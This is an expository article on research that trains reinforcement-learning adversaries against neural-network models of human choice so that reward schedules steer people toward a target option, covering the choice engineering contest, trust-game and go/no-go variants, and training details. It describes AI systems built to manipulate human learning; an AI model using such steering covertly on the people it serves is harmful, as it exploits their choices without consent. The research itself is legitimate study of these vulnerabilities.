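# Training adversaries to steer human learning with learned models of human choice

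## Steering a learner with a fixed budget of rewards

People tend to repeat choices that were rewarded, so whoever controls the rewards has some control over what people choose next. Since 2019 a few psychologists and computer scientists have trained computer programs to exert this control. They record how people choose when small payments are at stake and fit a mathematical model to the records. They then train a program against the model until it can allocate payments in a way that moves the model's choices in a given direction, and test the program on real people. Researchers call this program an adversary, by analogy with attacks on image-recognition software, although its goal may be benign.

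In the task behind this work, a participant chooses between two options on a screen 100 times. After each choice, the participant learns whether the chosen option paid a reward on that trial (one cent in the original version), but not whether the other option would have paid. A designer decides beforehand which options will pay on each trial, whether both, one or neither. The only rule is that each option must carry a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials.

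The rule assigns 25 rewards to each option. Someone who always picked the same option would collect 25 rewards, and someone who tossed a coin each time would average 25. The designer controls only the timing of the rewards and aims to get people to pick one option, the target action, as often as possible. Success is measured by the bias, which is the percentage of trials on which a person picks the target action. A bias of 50% means no preference.

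Timing alone can steer choices because people get only partial feedback. They never learn about a reward on an option they didn't pick, yet it still counts towards the 25. So a designer who can guess when people will avoid the non-target option can place that option's rewards on those trials. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes how people who seldom try the non-target option find few of its rewards, which gives them a reason to try it even less. They don't know that the rewards are evenly split. Someone who tries an option 30 times and finds 4 rewards will reasonably conclude that it gives a reward about 13% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

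### Three trials of Q-learning

To place rewards well, the designer needs some idea of how people turn past payoffs into their next choice. The usual starting point is Q-learning, a model from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards what to do. A Q-learner keeps one number for each option, its value, which is a running estimate of what the option pays. After each pick it updates the value of the option it picked:

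$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the chosen option gave a reward and 0 if it didn't. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. The value of the other option doesn't change. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) gives the same equation under its older name, the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

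The values then have to become a choice. The softmax rule does this by favouring the option with the higher value while leaving some room for the other. With two options the formula is

$$P(\text{target}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(Q_{\text{target}} - Q_{\text{other}})}}$$

where $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly the choice follows the values. At $\beta = 0$ the learner picks at random, and at very high $\beta$ it nearly always takes the better-looking option. A rule of this kind, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, is a policy.

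In a toy session of three trials, each option must carry exactly one reward, and a simulated learner has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 3$ (chosen only to keep the sums easy). The learner initially values both options at 0, so it is equally likely to pick either on trial 1. Suppose the designer puts the target's reward on trial 1 and the other option's reward on trial 3, and the learner happens to pick the target every time.

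- **Trial 1.** The target pays. Its value rises to $0 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0) = 0.5$, and the chance that the learner picks it again on trial 2 is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or 82%.
- **Trial 2.** Neither option carries a reward. The target's value falls to $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0 - 0.5) = 0.25$, which leaves a 68% chance of picking it on trial 3.
- **Trial 3.** The other option carries its reward, but the learner picks the target and gets nothing. The session ends, and the learner never finds out that the other option paid at all.

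Now suppose the learner makes the same three picks, but the target gives its reward on trial 3 instead of trial 1. With no reward on trials 1 and 2, both values stay at 0, and the learner still has a 50% chance of picking the target on trial 3. The reward then raises that chance to 82%, but there is no fourth trial. Both sessions use one reward, which influences two later choices in the first session and none in the second.

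The swapped session goes worse than this if the learner picks the other option on trial 1, because that pick is rewarded and the chance of picking the target on trial 2 drops to 18%. Averaged over every sequence of picks this learner could make, the first arrangement gives a bias of about 59% and the swapped one about 41%, on the same budget.

The update rule also makes it wasteful to give rewards in a row, because each one adds less than the last. For this learner, the first reward on the target raises its value by 0.5, the second by 0.25, and the third by 0.125.

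### Why fooling a classifier is an easier problem

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes adversaries built for human choice and tested on volunteers. It starts from the finding that changes too small for people to see can make a deep neural network misread an image. The analogy with image recognition is limited, because an attack on an image involves only one image and one answer. It leaves the network unchanged, so a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one.

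Each outcome in the two-option task affects the values behind all of the learner's later choices. In the worked example, the reward on trial 1 still left the learner with a 59% chance of choosing the target after two unrewarded picks. Rewards also come from a fixed budget, so a designer who considered only the next pick would put a reward on the target every time and run out after trial 25, with 75 trials left. Holding back too many rewards is a problem as well, because Dezfouli and colleagues had the software enforce the 25-reward rule. Once the number of rewards still to be assigned to an option equals the number of trials left, the software assigns that option a reward on every remaining trial, whether or not this helps steer the learner towards the target.

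The designer therefore faces a sequential problem, in which the value of a move depends on everything that comes after it. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for solving such problems, and this research uses it both as a theory of how people learn and as the procedure that trains the adversary. At each trial, the adversary uses the learner's past choices and rewards, along with the remaining budget, to choose one of four moves for the next trial (a reward on both options, on the target only, on the other only, or on neither). It scores a point whenever the learner picks the target. Dezfouli and colleagues distinguish the learner reward, which the learner receives, from the adversarial reward, which trains the adversary.

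A closely related idea in research on groups of learning agents is opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what another agent will learn, as well as for their immediate reward. The two-option task is a one-sided case because the person learns during the session, while the designer fixes its policy beforehand and has no stake in the person's earnings.

### The choice engineering competition

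The task comes from Dan and Loewenstein's (2019) *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, a call for entries to an academic contest. They began with the economist Richard Thaler's "choice architecture", which uses findings from psychology to nudge people's decisions without changing what the options are worth. Those findings are mostly qualitative, giving the direction of an effect but not its size. Dan and Loewenstein wondered whether quantitative models could improve choice architecture as they had improved the building of bridges and engines, and they named the hoped-for result choice engineering. They asked the field, "Are current models of choice accurate enough to engineer behavior?"

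The 25-reward rule makes the problem hard enough to need a model. Without it, the obvious strategy is to reward every target choice and nothing else. Limits on rewards are also closer to most real situations. Dan and Loewenstein give the example of someone who runs a seminar, knows from last year which guest lecturers are interesting, and has to spread them over the weeks so that students keep turning up.

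A choice architect working without equations might rely on the primacy effect, the outsized influence of early experience, and put the target's 25 rewards on the first 25 trials and the other option's on the last 25. *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning* (Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein, 2013) analysed more than 200,000 choices and found that the first outcome has a large and lasting effect on people's later choices. It also found that Q-learning can reproduce this effect if the first outcome resets an option's value to that outcome. In the toy session, a reset would raise the target's value to 1 after one reward and the chance of picking it again to 95%, compared with 82% under the ordinary update.

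A choice engineer would use a model to search for the best schedule. There are about $6 \times 10^{46}$ ways to place the rewards in advance, too many to try on people, but the engineer can simulate a great many of them with a model. To show what such a search could gain, Dan and Loewenstein simulated learners that followed Q-learning and compared five ways of placing the rewards. Two of the five were optimised against CATIE, a rival model of human choice and the wrong one for these learners.

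| How the designer placed the rewards | Bias of the simulated Q-learner |
|---|---|
| By the primacy rule of thumb | 55% |
| In advance, optimised for Q-learning | 64% |
| In advance, optimised for CATIE | 53% |
| Trial by trial, optimised for Q-learning | 70% |
| Trial by trial, optimised for CATIE | 52% |

The update rule may explain why the rule of thumb does so badly. The first few rewards raise the target's value close to its maximum, and the rest of the 25 add little. Neither option is rewarded for the next 50 trials, and the preference fades. If it has faded completely by trial 76, the last 25 trials repeat the first 25 with the options swapped, and the learner shifts towards the other option as it receives all its rewards. The designer's net gain is roughly the time the preference took to fade.

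To produce the trial-by-trial schedules, Dan and Loewenstein trained a deep neural network to assign each trial's rewards based on the choices and rewards so far. A schedule that reacts to the person in this way is called dynamic, or closed-loop, while one that is the same for everybody is static, or open-loop. With an accurate model, the best dynamic schedule can't do worse than the best static one, since it can ignore what the person does. The extra six points come from reacting to chance variation in each session. There might be more to gain with real people, because they also differ in how they learn.

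The rows for CATIE should worry an engineer, because optimising hard against the wrong model gave a smaller bias than the rule of thumb did, and reacting to the learner trial by trial did not help. The 64% and 70% figures are best cases, because the designer in those simulations knew exactly how the learner worked, and nobody knows that about people.

Dan and Loewenstein saw this sensitivity as useful. Psychologists normally compare models by how much of the variation in a dataset each one explains. This requires agreeing on a penalty for complicated models, which is hard, and it usually tests models only in a narrow range of conditions. Ranking models by how well the schedules designed with them steer people avoids the need for a penalty, because the ranking depends on the effect on choices, whatever the model's complexity. It also allows rules of thumb to be compared with equations. But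 the ranking doesn't depend only on accuracy. A crude model could rank first because it captures the one habit that matters for this task, and a model that is better overall could rank lower because the search happened to settle on a schedule that relies on one of its errors.

The organisers opened the contest to anyone, trained in the field or not. Entrants could submit either a static schedule or a program that sets the rewards trial by trial, or one of each, with a short note on whether they had used a model or a rule of thumb. The organisers supplied practice data, described on their page *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*. In these data, 400 people had each played one of 20 random schedules that obeyed the rule, with 20 people per schedule, and another 100 had played an uneven version in which one option gave rewards on 33 trials and the other on 17. The organisers would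 then test the entries on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, assigning more participants to the schedules that were doing best so far. The entry with the highest average bias in each track would win.

Choice engineering needs an accurate model of the learner, and Q-learning was always a doubtful candidate. The winning program did not use it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote that program by hand around people's liking for regular patterns, and report a bias of about 70%. Later work on human learning has added to the doubts about Q-learning. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues suspect that the linear update, which always moves the value by the same fraction of the surprise, is too simple (*Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, 2025). Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues question the broader assumption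 that a few slowly updated numbers can both summarize a person's past rewards and drive the next choice (*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, 2026).

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a recurrent neural network to people's choices instead of writing a better equation. This kind of network carries an internal state from one trial to the next, so it can in principle learn any way that people's choices depend on the past.

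## Fitting a recurrent network to human choices

An adversary learns by trial and error over a huge number of sessions, and people are too slow and too expensive to supply them. For the two-option task, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of training settings and tested the adversary at nine points during training with each combination, using 2,000 simulated sessions per test. Choosing the best version therefore took 324,000 sessions. Their human participants earned at least $0.40 each, so the same comparison with people would have cost about $130,000, before counting the training itself.

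They therefore fitted the recurrent network, which they call the learner model, to records of ordinary play, and then trained the adversary against it. The records may already exist, as they did for the two-option task, where Dan and Loewenstein had published them. One fitted model can be used to train several adversaries with different goals.

While the adversary trains, the learner model has to play entire sessions on its own, which is harder than predicting a person's next choice. A small error in how it responds to a reward can grow over 100 trials. The model also has to respond realistically to schedules unlike any in the records, because a schedule that steers people well will usually be odd.

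### From the last reward to the next choice

On each trial, the learner model receives the person's last action, the reward that followed it, and the current observation (what the screen shows now). In the two-option task, the screen always shows the same two squares, so the observation adds no information. The model's memory of earlier trials is its internal state, a short list of numbers, one for each cell of the network.

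The cells are gated recurrent units, a standard design. When a new trial's inputs arrive, the number $h$ in a cell changes by

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + z\,(c - h_{\text{old}})$$

Here $c$ is a candidate value and $z$ is a gate between 0 and 1. The network computes both from the new inputs and its cells' current values. When $z$ is 0, the cell keeps its old value, and when $z$ is 1, it replaces that value with $c$.

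This is the Q-learning update with $z$ in place of the constant $\alpha$ and $c$ in place of the reward $r$, but in the network, the size and direction of the step can both depend on everything that came before. For example, a reward can have less effect after a long losing streak, or make the person less likely to choose the option that produced it.

Finally, the network turns the numbers in its cells into a score for each action. A softmax, which works for any number of actions, then converts the scores into probabilities.

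Fitting changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how inputs and internal state combine. The researchers then freeze the weights. During a session, only the internal state changes, which lets the network imitate someone who is still learning.

### Scoring the predictions

The fit minimises a loss that adds up how badly the model predicted every choice by every person:

$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_n}\log \pi_t^n(a_t^n)$$

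$\Theta$ stands for all the weights, $N$ for the number of people, and $T_n$ for the number of trials person $n$ completed. The term $\pi_t^n(a_t^n)$ is the probability the model assigned to the action person $n$ took on trial $t$.

Suppose a person plays the three-trial toy session from the previous section. The target gives a reward on trial 1, no option gives one on trial 2, and the person picks the target twice and then switches. The table compares the toy Q-learner's predictions with those of an imaginary network that has learned a tendency to switch after an unrewarded trial.

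| Trial | Choice | Q-learner's probability | Loss | Network's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Target | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 3 | Other | 0.32 | 1.14 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Total | | | 2.03 | | 1.49 |

Tossing a coin would score 2.08, so the Q-learner predicts this person's choices barely better than chance. Each total is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the whole sequence of choices, which was 13% for the Q-learner, 22.5% for the network and 12.5% for a coin. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model gives a 1% probability to the choice the person then makes, that trial alone adds 4.6 to its loss.

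A ten-cell network of this kind has around 440 weights, compared with two parameters for Q-learning, so it can keep lowering the loss by memorising noise in the records. Dezfouli and colleagues guarded against this with early stopping, which ends the fitting before memorisation does much harm. They used ten-fold cross-validation to choose the number of training steps and the network size, from 3, 5, 8 or 10 cells. For each size, they split the records into ten parts, fitted the network on nine, tested it on the tenth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. They then refitted the network on all the data, using the size and number of steps that had best predicted the held-out records.

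The method also had to cover two other tasks. In a go/no-go task, people press a key for a common shape but not for a rare one. In a ten-round trust game, an investor sends money to a partner, who may return some of it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan list the best-performing settings in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

| Records | Learners | Cells | Fitting steps |
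|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option task, simulated Q-learners | 1,000 | 5 | 46,700 |
| Two-option task, people | 484 | 10 | 1,100 |
| Go/no-go task, people | 770 | 8 | 11,600 |
| Trust game, people | 232 | 3 | 700 |

The trust game supplied only 2,320 decisions, which probably explains why the network chosen for it had just three cells. For the human two-option data, the largest network tested did best, so a bigger one might have predicted better still. The simulated learners all followed one rule with the same parameters, so longer fitting kept improving the network's copy of them. With people, further fitting soon stopped improving predictions on the held-back records. This difference may explain why fitting ran for 46,700 steps on the simulated learners and 1,100 on people.

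### What a hand-written model leaves out

Researchers had already applied recurrent networks to this kind of data. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2020) used them to predict moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) still uses the same setup, with pairs of choices and rewards as input and softmax probabilities as output. *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) introduced the direct forerunner of the learner model. In that study, 101 people, about two thirds of them patients with depression or bipolar disorder, pressed one of two buttons to win snacks. One button gave a snack more often than the other, but neither did so on more than a quarter of presses.

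In the healthy and depressed groups, winning a snack made people *less* likely to press the same button again. Plain Q-learning can't reproduce this with any parameters, because a reward always raises the value of the rewarded option. The model could still learn which button was better, so a check on overall performance would not have revealed the problem.

The team then improved the equation, as modellers usually do, by using a generalised form of Q-learning with several values per action. This model captured the switching, as did a regression on past choices and rewards. Both missed another habit, strongest in the bipolar group, of alternating between the buttons in runs of equal length. The recurrent network learned both habits without anyone having to identify them first, and it predicted the choices of left-out participants better than every other model in all three groups. The comparison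 slightly favours the network, because the team chose its size using the same participants on whom they reported its accuracy.

As in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, an adversary trained on the wrong model lost most of its effect. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary trained on Q-learners against the learner model fitted to people, it produced a bias of 58.1%, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that model. Against Q-learners, the adversary trained on the human-fitted model produced a bias of 55.2%, compared with 73.8% for the one trained on Q-learners.

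The network's drawback is that nobody can tell from its weights what patterns of choice it has learned. The assumptions in a hand-written model are explicit, so if the model fails, the modeller knows what to change. A hand-written model also needs far less data.

### One model for everybody

The learner model uses a single set of weights for all participants, although people differ. In *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024) fitted a separate two-cell network to each of 641 people choosing between slot machines. For some people, a good payout on one machine made the other less attractive by about as much as it made the first more attractive. For others, a payout on one machine barely affected the value of the other. A well-timed reward on the target would therefore shift preference toward it about twice as much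 in the first group as in the second.

In *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*, Chen, Chirra and colleagues (2024) object to common models because someone who has seen a phishing email before will treat the next one differently from someone who hasn't. Their networks used each person's earlier emails, answers and outcomes to predict the next answer, and predicted better than a hand-written model of memory.

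A recurrent network can partly adapt to individuals with weights shared across people. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues point out that a network fitted to a mixture of fast and slow learners can infer from the first few trials which type a person is, and adjust its later predictions. People presumably don't infer their own learning speed this way, so the network may predict well through a process that people don't use. This is a problem for psychology, but the adaptation is useful for steering because the adversary always faces a new person, for whom no separate model exists yet.

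Individual models also need more data than a 100-trial session supplies. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) found that networks fitted to single animals needed between 500 and 3,000 trials each to outperform hand-written models. To reduce this requirement, the team used distillation. They trained a large "teacher" network on data from all individuals, then trained a small network for each individual to match the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the choices alone. In one mouse task, this cut the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350.

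### Very small networks and a very large one

Ji-An and colleagues mainly wanted networks that people can understand. In tasks with monkeys, rats and mice, networks of one to four units beat more than 30 hand-written models at predicting choices. With so few units, a researcher can plot how each outcome changes the animal's preference. The plots showed patterns that the usual equations leave out, such as a learning rate that depends on how strong the current preference is. In three somewhat richer tasks with people, 5 to 20 units worked best, so the learner model's three to ten cells seem about right.

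It is debatable whether such plots show how people think. *Recurrent neural network dynamics may not purely reflect cognitive strategies*, a commentary on the work, suggests that the networks may partly track whether a participant is paying attention. This could also affect steering. A network might have learned that a certain pattern of choices and rewards goes with boredom, and therefore with random choices. That prediction holds in ordinary sessions, where boredom precedes the pattern, but may fail when an adversary produces the pattern in an attentive participant.

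Other work replaces the small network with a much larger language model. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. On participants left out of training, Centaur's loss, as defined above and averaged over choices, was 0.44, against 0.56 for hand-written models. This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, and the hand-written models about 57%.

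The designer of an adversary could describe a new task to Centaur in words and use it as a stand-in for human participants without first collecting records of their choices. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur still predicted human choices better than a hand-written model when they changed the cover story of a task from its training from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they gave it a three-option task, though its training had included none.

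Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns whether it is a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs can't show that the same process produced them. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) adds that Centaur does only one task, completing stories about people in experiments. Someone designing an adversary could accept all of these criticisms, because a model standing in for a person only has to behave like one.

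Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that it doesn't behave like one either, at least when it runs on its own. They distinguish predictive performance, in which the model predicts each choice from the person's real history, from generative performance, in which the history consists of the model's own choices. For example, if two options give a reward 80% and 20% of the time and these rates swap after trial 50, a model that repeats the last choice will predict people quite well, because people mostly repeat their choices. When the same model runs on its own, it picks one option and keeps choosing it after the swap.

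Centaur had a milder version of this fault. It predicted choices in the swapping task better than the original Llama did, but when it played alone, its switch to the better option was weak, and in some runs it never switched. Llama switched more convincingly. The test data came from a simulated learner, not from people, though people do switch within several trials. In another task with two slot machines, Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more choices ahead of it.

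Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on its own choices in that second task and found an average score close to the human one, 54.1 against 52.8. Both findings can be right, because different patterns of choice can earn similar totals. But an adversary exploits the pattern, so one trained against a model that sticks with one option regardless of reward would learn that it can stop rewarding choices of the target early on. Real people would then stop choosing it.

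### Where the records run out

A model that generates lifelike sessions under ordinary conditions may still make mistakes under attack. The cause can be covariate shift, a gap between the situations the model learned from and those in which it is used. In offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from fixed records alone, researchers call such mistakes extrapolation error.

This can easily happen in the two-option task. Suppose an adversary opens with five rewards in a row on the target. If 25 rewards fall at random over 100 trials, about one schedule in 1,400 opens that way. The contest's practice data included only 20 random schedules, so the chance that any of them did is roughly 1.4%. The learner model still outputs a probability for people's next choice after such an opening, but it has had hardly any chance to learn the right one.

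Cross-validation won't reveal the problem, because the held-back records come from the same ordinary play. Suppose a situation occurs in one trial in a thousand, and the model assigns only 1% probability to the choice people always make in it. That error adds less than 0.005 to the average loss, which is tiny compared with the 0.12 difference between Centaur and the hand-written models. But an adversary could create that situation on every other trial.

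Training the adversary also tends to find such errors in the choice model, because the adversary's score doesn't depend on why the model picks the target. If the model overestimates how likely people are to stay with the target after an unusual sequence of rewards, the adversary can score by producing that sequence repeatedly, and the simulation won't show that real people would have switched. A model with a slightly worse average loss could therefore be a better substitute for people if its errors are harder to exploit.

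Dezfouli and colleagues kept the networks small to address this problem. This is reasonable, because a network with few cells has less room for strange behaviour where it has no data and will tend to continue the broad trends it learned elsewhere. But those trends can also be wrong outside the records, and Dezfouli and colleagues don't report how networks of different sizes performed under attack. Their supplement varies the adversary's settings but not the learner model's.

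Dezfouli and colleagues' results are consistent with covariate shift doing a modest amount of damage. With simulated Q-learners, the adversary achieved almost the same bias against the real algorithm (73.4%) as against the network trained to copy it (73.8%), so the shift did little harm where the network had captured the learning rule. With people, the drop was larger, from 76.4% in simulation to 70% in the human test. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those in the training data. Covariate shift would also lower the figure, and a single round of testing can't separate the two explanations.

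More rounds of fitting and testing might help. Dezfouli and colleagues propose a loop for designing experiments in which researchers fit the learner model, train an adversary that sets the conditions in advance, and test those conditions on people. If people don't behave as intended, the researchers refit the model with the new data included and repeat the process. Each round supplies data from exactly the situations that the last adversary exploited. It also requires new participants, and the next adversary may find other situations where the refitted model is wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues conjecture that the loop "will often converge", but they ran only one pass in their own experiments.

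## Training the adversary against the fitted model

Once the learner model is frozen, the adversary can practice against it for as many sessions as it needs without human participants. Reinforcement learning algorithms require the problem to be stated as a Markov decision process, which specifies a state (everything needed to predict what can happen next), a set of moves, a rule for how the state changes, and a reward.

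In the two-option task, the state before trial $t$ consists of the learner model's internal state $x_t$, the trial number, and the number of rewards already assigned to each option. The adversary's move is one of the four reward assignments. The learner model then picks an option $a_t$ at random, using the probabilities from its softmax, and receives the learner reward $r_t$ if that option carries one. Its next internal state is

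$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, r_t)$$

where $f$ is the frozen network. The adversarial reward $R_t$ is 1 if the model picked the target and 0 if it didn't. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{100} R_t\right]$$

Because a session has 100 trials, this total is also the expected bias in percent.

As in the toy session, a reward can influence only later choices, so trial 100 is an ideal place for one of the other option's 25 rewards.

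### Why the internal state is enough

A complete record of the session would be an unwieldy input for the adversary. Each trial has four possible outcomes (either option, with or without a reward), so there are about a million possible histories after 10 trials and $4 \times 10^{59}$ after 99. The adversary doesn't need this record because the learner model's only memory is the numbers in its cells. If two histories leave the same numbers there, the model will respond to future rewards in the same way after both.

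*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) uses the same idea for attacks on bandit algorithms, which are programs that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. There, the state consists of the algorithm's statistics, such as its estimate of each option's average payoff and how many times it has tried each one. The attacker can observe the algorithm fully. It intercepts the reward after each choice and alters it as little as possible. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built sets the rewards in advance and has to use its whole budget. It also depends on a network's approximation of how people learn. If people remember something the network doesn't track, two people with the same internal state in the model may behave differently.

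The learner model's internal state doesn't track how much of the reward budget has been used, because a reward on the option the learner didn't pick doesn't affect it. The adversary therefore also needs the reward counts, along with the trial number to work out how many trials remain. Dezfouli and colleagues also supplied the learner model's current choice probabilities. These add no information, since they follow from the internal state, but they sped up training. With the ten-cell network fitted to people, the adversary receives 15 numbers as input.

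### Enforcing the budget

The adversary doesn't have to learn the 25-reward rule, because the task software overrides any move that would break it. Once an option has been assigned 25 rewards, the software assigns it no more. If 21 of an option's 25 rewards are still unassigned after trial 79, the software assigns one on each of the 21 remaining trials. If only 20 were unassigned, the adversary could still leave the option unrewarded on one of those trials.

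A forced run of rewards hurts the adversary most when it falls on the non-target option and the target has none left. During those 21 trials, choosing the non-target option always earns a reward and choosing the target never does. Practice sessions that end this way have low totals, which lower the adversary's estimates of the moves that led there. So although the software enforces the rule, the adversary still has to learn to plan for it.

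The go/no-go task has a similar rule. The rare shape must appear on exactly 10% of the 350 trials, so the adversary controls only the order of the shapes. The trust game has no fixed budget. The experimenter triples the investment, and the adversary, playing the partner, returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible. Its reward in each round is the tripled investment minus the repayment, so each unit it returns lowers that reward by a point but may bring a larger investment later. They trained another version to equalise the two players' earnings. Its reward is zero until the last round, when it loses a point for every unit of difference between their totals.

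### Two training algorithms

For the two-option task and the trust game, Dezfouli and colleagues used deep Q-learning. This is related to the Q-learning rule from the toy session, but its values mean something different. The toy learner's values estimate what an option pays now. The adversary's value $V(s, u)$ estimates how many target choices will occur from now to the end of the session if it makes move $u$ in state $s$ and the best available moves after that. A neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units computes this value for each of the four moves. After a practice trial, training shifts the estimate for the move just made towards

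$$R_t + \max_{u'} V(s_{t+1}, u')$$

which is the point just scored, if any, plus the value of the best move in the next state. (The standard algorithm usually counts future points slightly less than present ones.)

The toy learner, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 3$, is simple enough to calculate such values exactly. Suppose that three trials remain, and the adversary has no rewards left to assign to the target and two left for the other option. It can place one on the last trial, where it cannot affect any later choice, but it has to place the second now or on the next trial. The table shows the expected number of target choices over the three trials for two learners with different histories.

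| State of the learner | Chance of picking the target now | Reward on the other option now | Reward on the other option next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of 0.75 for the target and 0 for the other option, after two target rewards in a row | 90% | 2.31 | 2.27 |
| Both values at 0, after finding no rewards | 50% | 1.24 | 1.34 |

The adversary should place the reward immediately with the learner who prefers the target, because this learner has only a 10% chance of finding it now, and that chance will probably grow as the preference fades. It should wait with the undecided learner, because a reward found now would affect two later choices, and a reward found on the next trial would affect only one.

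A closed-loop adversary can make a different move for each learner. If it meets both equally often, it averages 1.82 target choices. An open-loop adversary must make the same move for both, and its best option, waiting, averages 1.81. The gain from this one decision is tiny, but the adversary makes a decision on almost every trial. The advantage of reacting to the learner in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, 70% against 64%, presumably comes from many such small gains.

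Early in training the value estimates are unreliable, so the adversary has to try moves with low estimated values. It makes a random move with a small probability, $\varepsilon$, and the highest-valued move otherwise. The algorithm also stores recent trials in a buffer and updates the network on random draws from it, so it can use each trial many times.

Dezfouli and colleagues switched to advantage actor–critic for the go/no-go task, which is three and a half times as long as the two-option task. This method trains two networks. The actor outputs the probability that the next trial will show the common or the rare shape, and the critic estimates how many errors the learner model will make from that point on. The advantage of a choice of shape is the number of errors that follow it minus the critic's estimate. Training makes choices with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative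 advantage less likely.

Dezfouli and colleagues say they switched from deep Q-learning to an actor–critic because of the task's length, but don't explain further. One likely explanation is that deep Q-learning passes information about a late outcome back one trial at a time, through a long chain of estimates, whereas an actor–critic can use the errors that occurred over several trials. The actor can settle too early on a mediocre sequence, so they added a bonus for varying its moves and tried two sizes of bonus. The smaller one produced more errors in 1,500 simulated sessions.

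The go/no-go adversary is open-loop. Its only inputs are the trial number and how often each shape has appeared. During training, its score depends on the learner model's errors, so it can still find orderings that work well on average. Two participants may get different sequences because the actor outputs probabilities and each shape is sampled from them. An open-loop adversary is also practical because it doesn't need the learner model after training.

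In all three tasks, the learner model's weights stay fixed however often an adversary exploits it. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) instead studies a learning program that trains together with an attacker that corrupts its rewards. In bandit tasks where the attacker corrupted 40% of steps, standard learners lost more of the reward they could have earned when the attack budget was larger. The program trained alongside the attacker learned to recover, and training against a weak attacker also helped it against stronger ones. People might likewise become wary after several sessions with an adversary. A learner model fitted to ordinary play has no examples of wary people, so its simulations apply best to someone who has never met an adversary and doesn't suspect one.

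### Choosing the best of 162 adversaries

Deep Q-learning can give very different results depending on its settings. For the two-option task, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of buffer size (200,000 or 400,000 trials), $\varepsilon$ (0.01, 0.1 or 0.2) and learning rate (three values). They tested each combination after every 100,000 training steps up to 900,000. For each learner model, this gave them 162 candidates, and they kept the one with the highest average bias over 2,000 simulated sessions.

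The larger buffer worked best against both learner models. The best adversary for the network fitted to people used $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.0001, while the best one for the network fitted to Q-learners used $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.001. The trust-game search covered the same 18 combinations, with only three tests each but 15,000 simulations per test.

Picking the highest score out of 162 can select a candidate that scored well by chance, but this effect is small with 2,000 sessions per candidate. If the bias varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 15 points, each candidate's average has a standard error of about a third of a point.

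Errors in the learner model are a bigger concern than random variation between simulations, because they don't average out. Suppose one candidate adversary achieves 76% in simulation by exploiting a quirk of the model that people lack, and would achieve 66% with people. Another achieves 74% in simulation and would achieve 71% with people. The procedure picks the first, and would do so more reliably with two million simulations than with 2,000.

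The designer could reduce this risk by fitting a second learner model to different participants and keeping only an adversary that does well against both. This would catch quirks caused by chance features of one set of records, but not gaps that both sets share. The designer could also use conservative Q-learning, a method from offline reinforcement learning that lowers the estimated value of moves missing from the records. Dezfouli and colleagues leave such remedies to future work.

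### Running the adversary with a person

When a real participant takes part, the learner model no longer makes choices and only tracks the session. Before each of the 100 trials, the adversary uses the model's current internal state to set which options will give a reward. The participant picks an option and sees a smiling face for a reward or a sad face for none. The software then sends the choice and its outcome to the learner model, which updates its internal state as if it had made the choice itself.

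Neither network's weights change during the session. The adversary gets all its information about the participant's past behaviour from the learner model's ten cells. If those cells start from the same values for everyone, as is usual, and the adversary always makes its highest-valued move, all participants face the same assignment on trial 1. After that, their sessions diverge as their picks and rewards differ.

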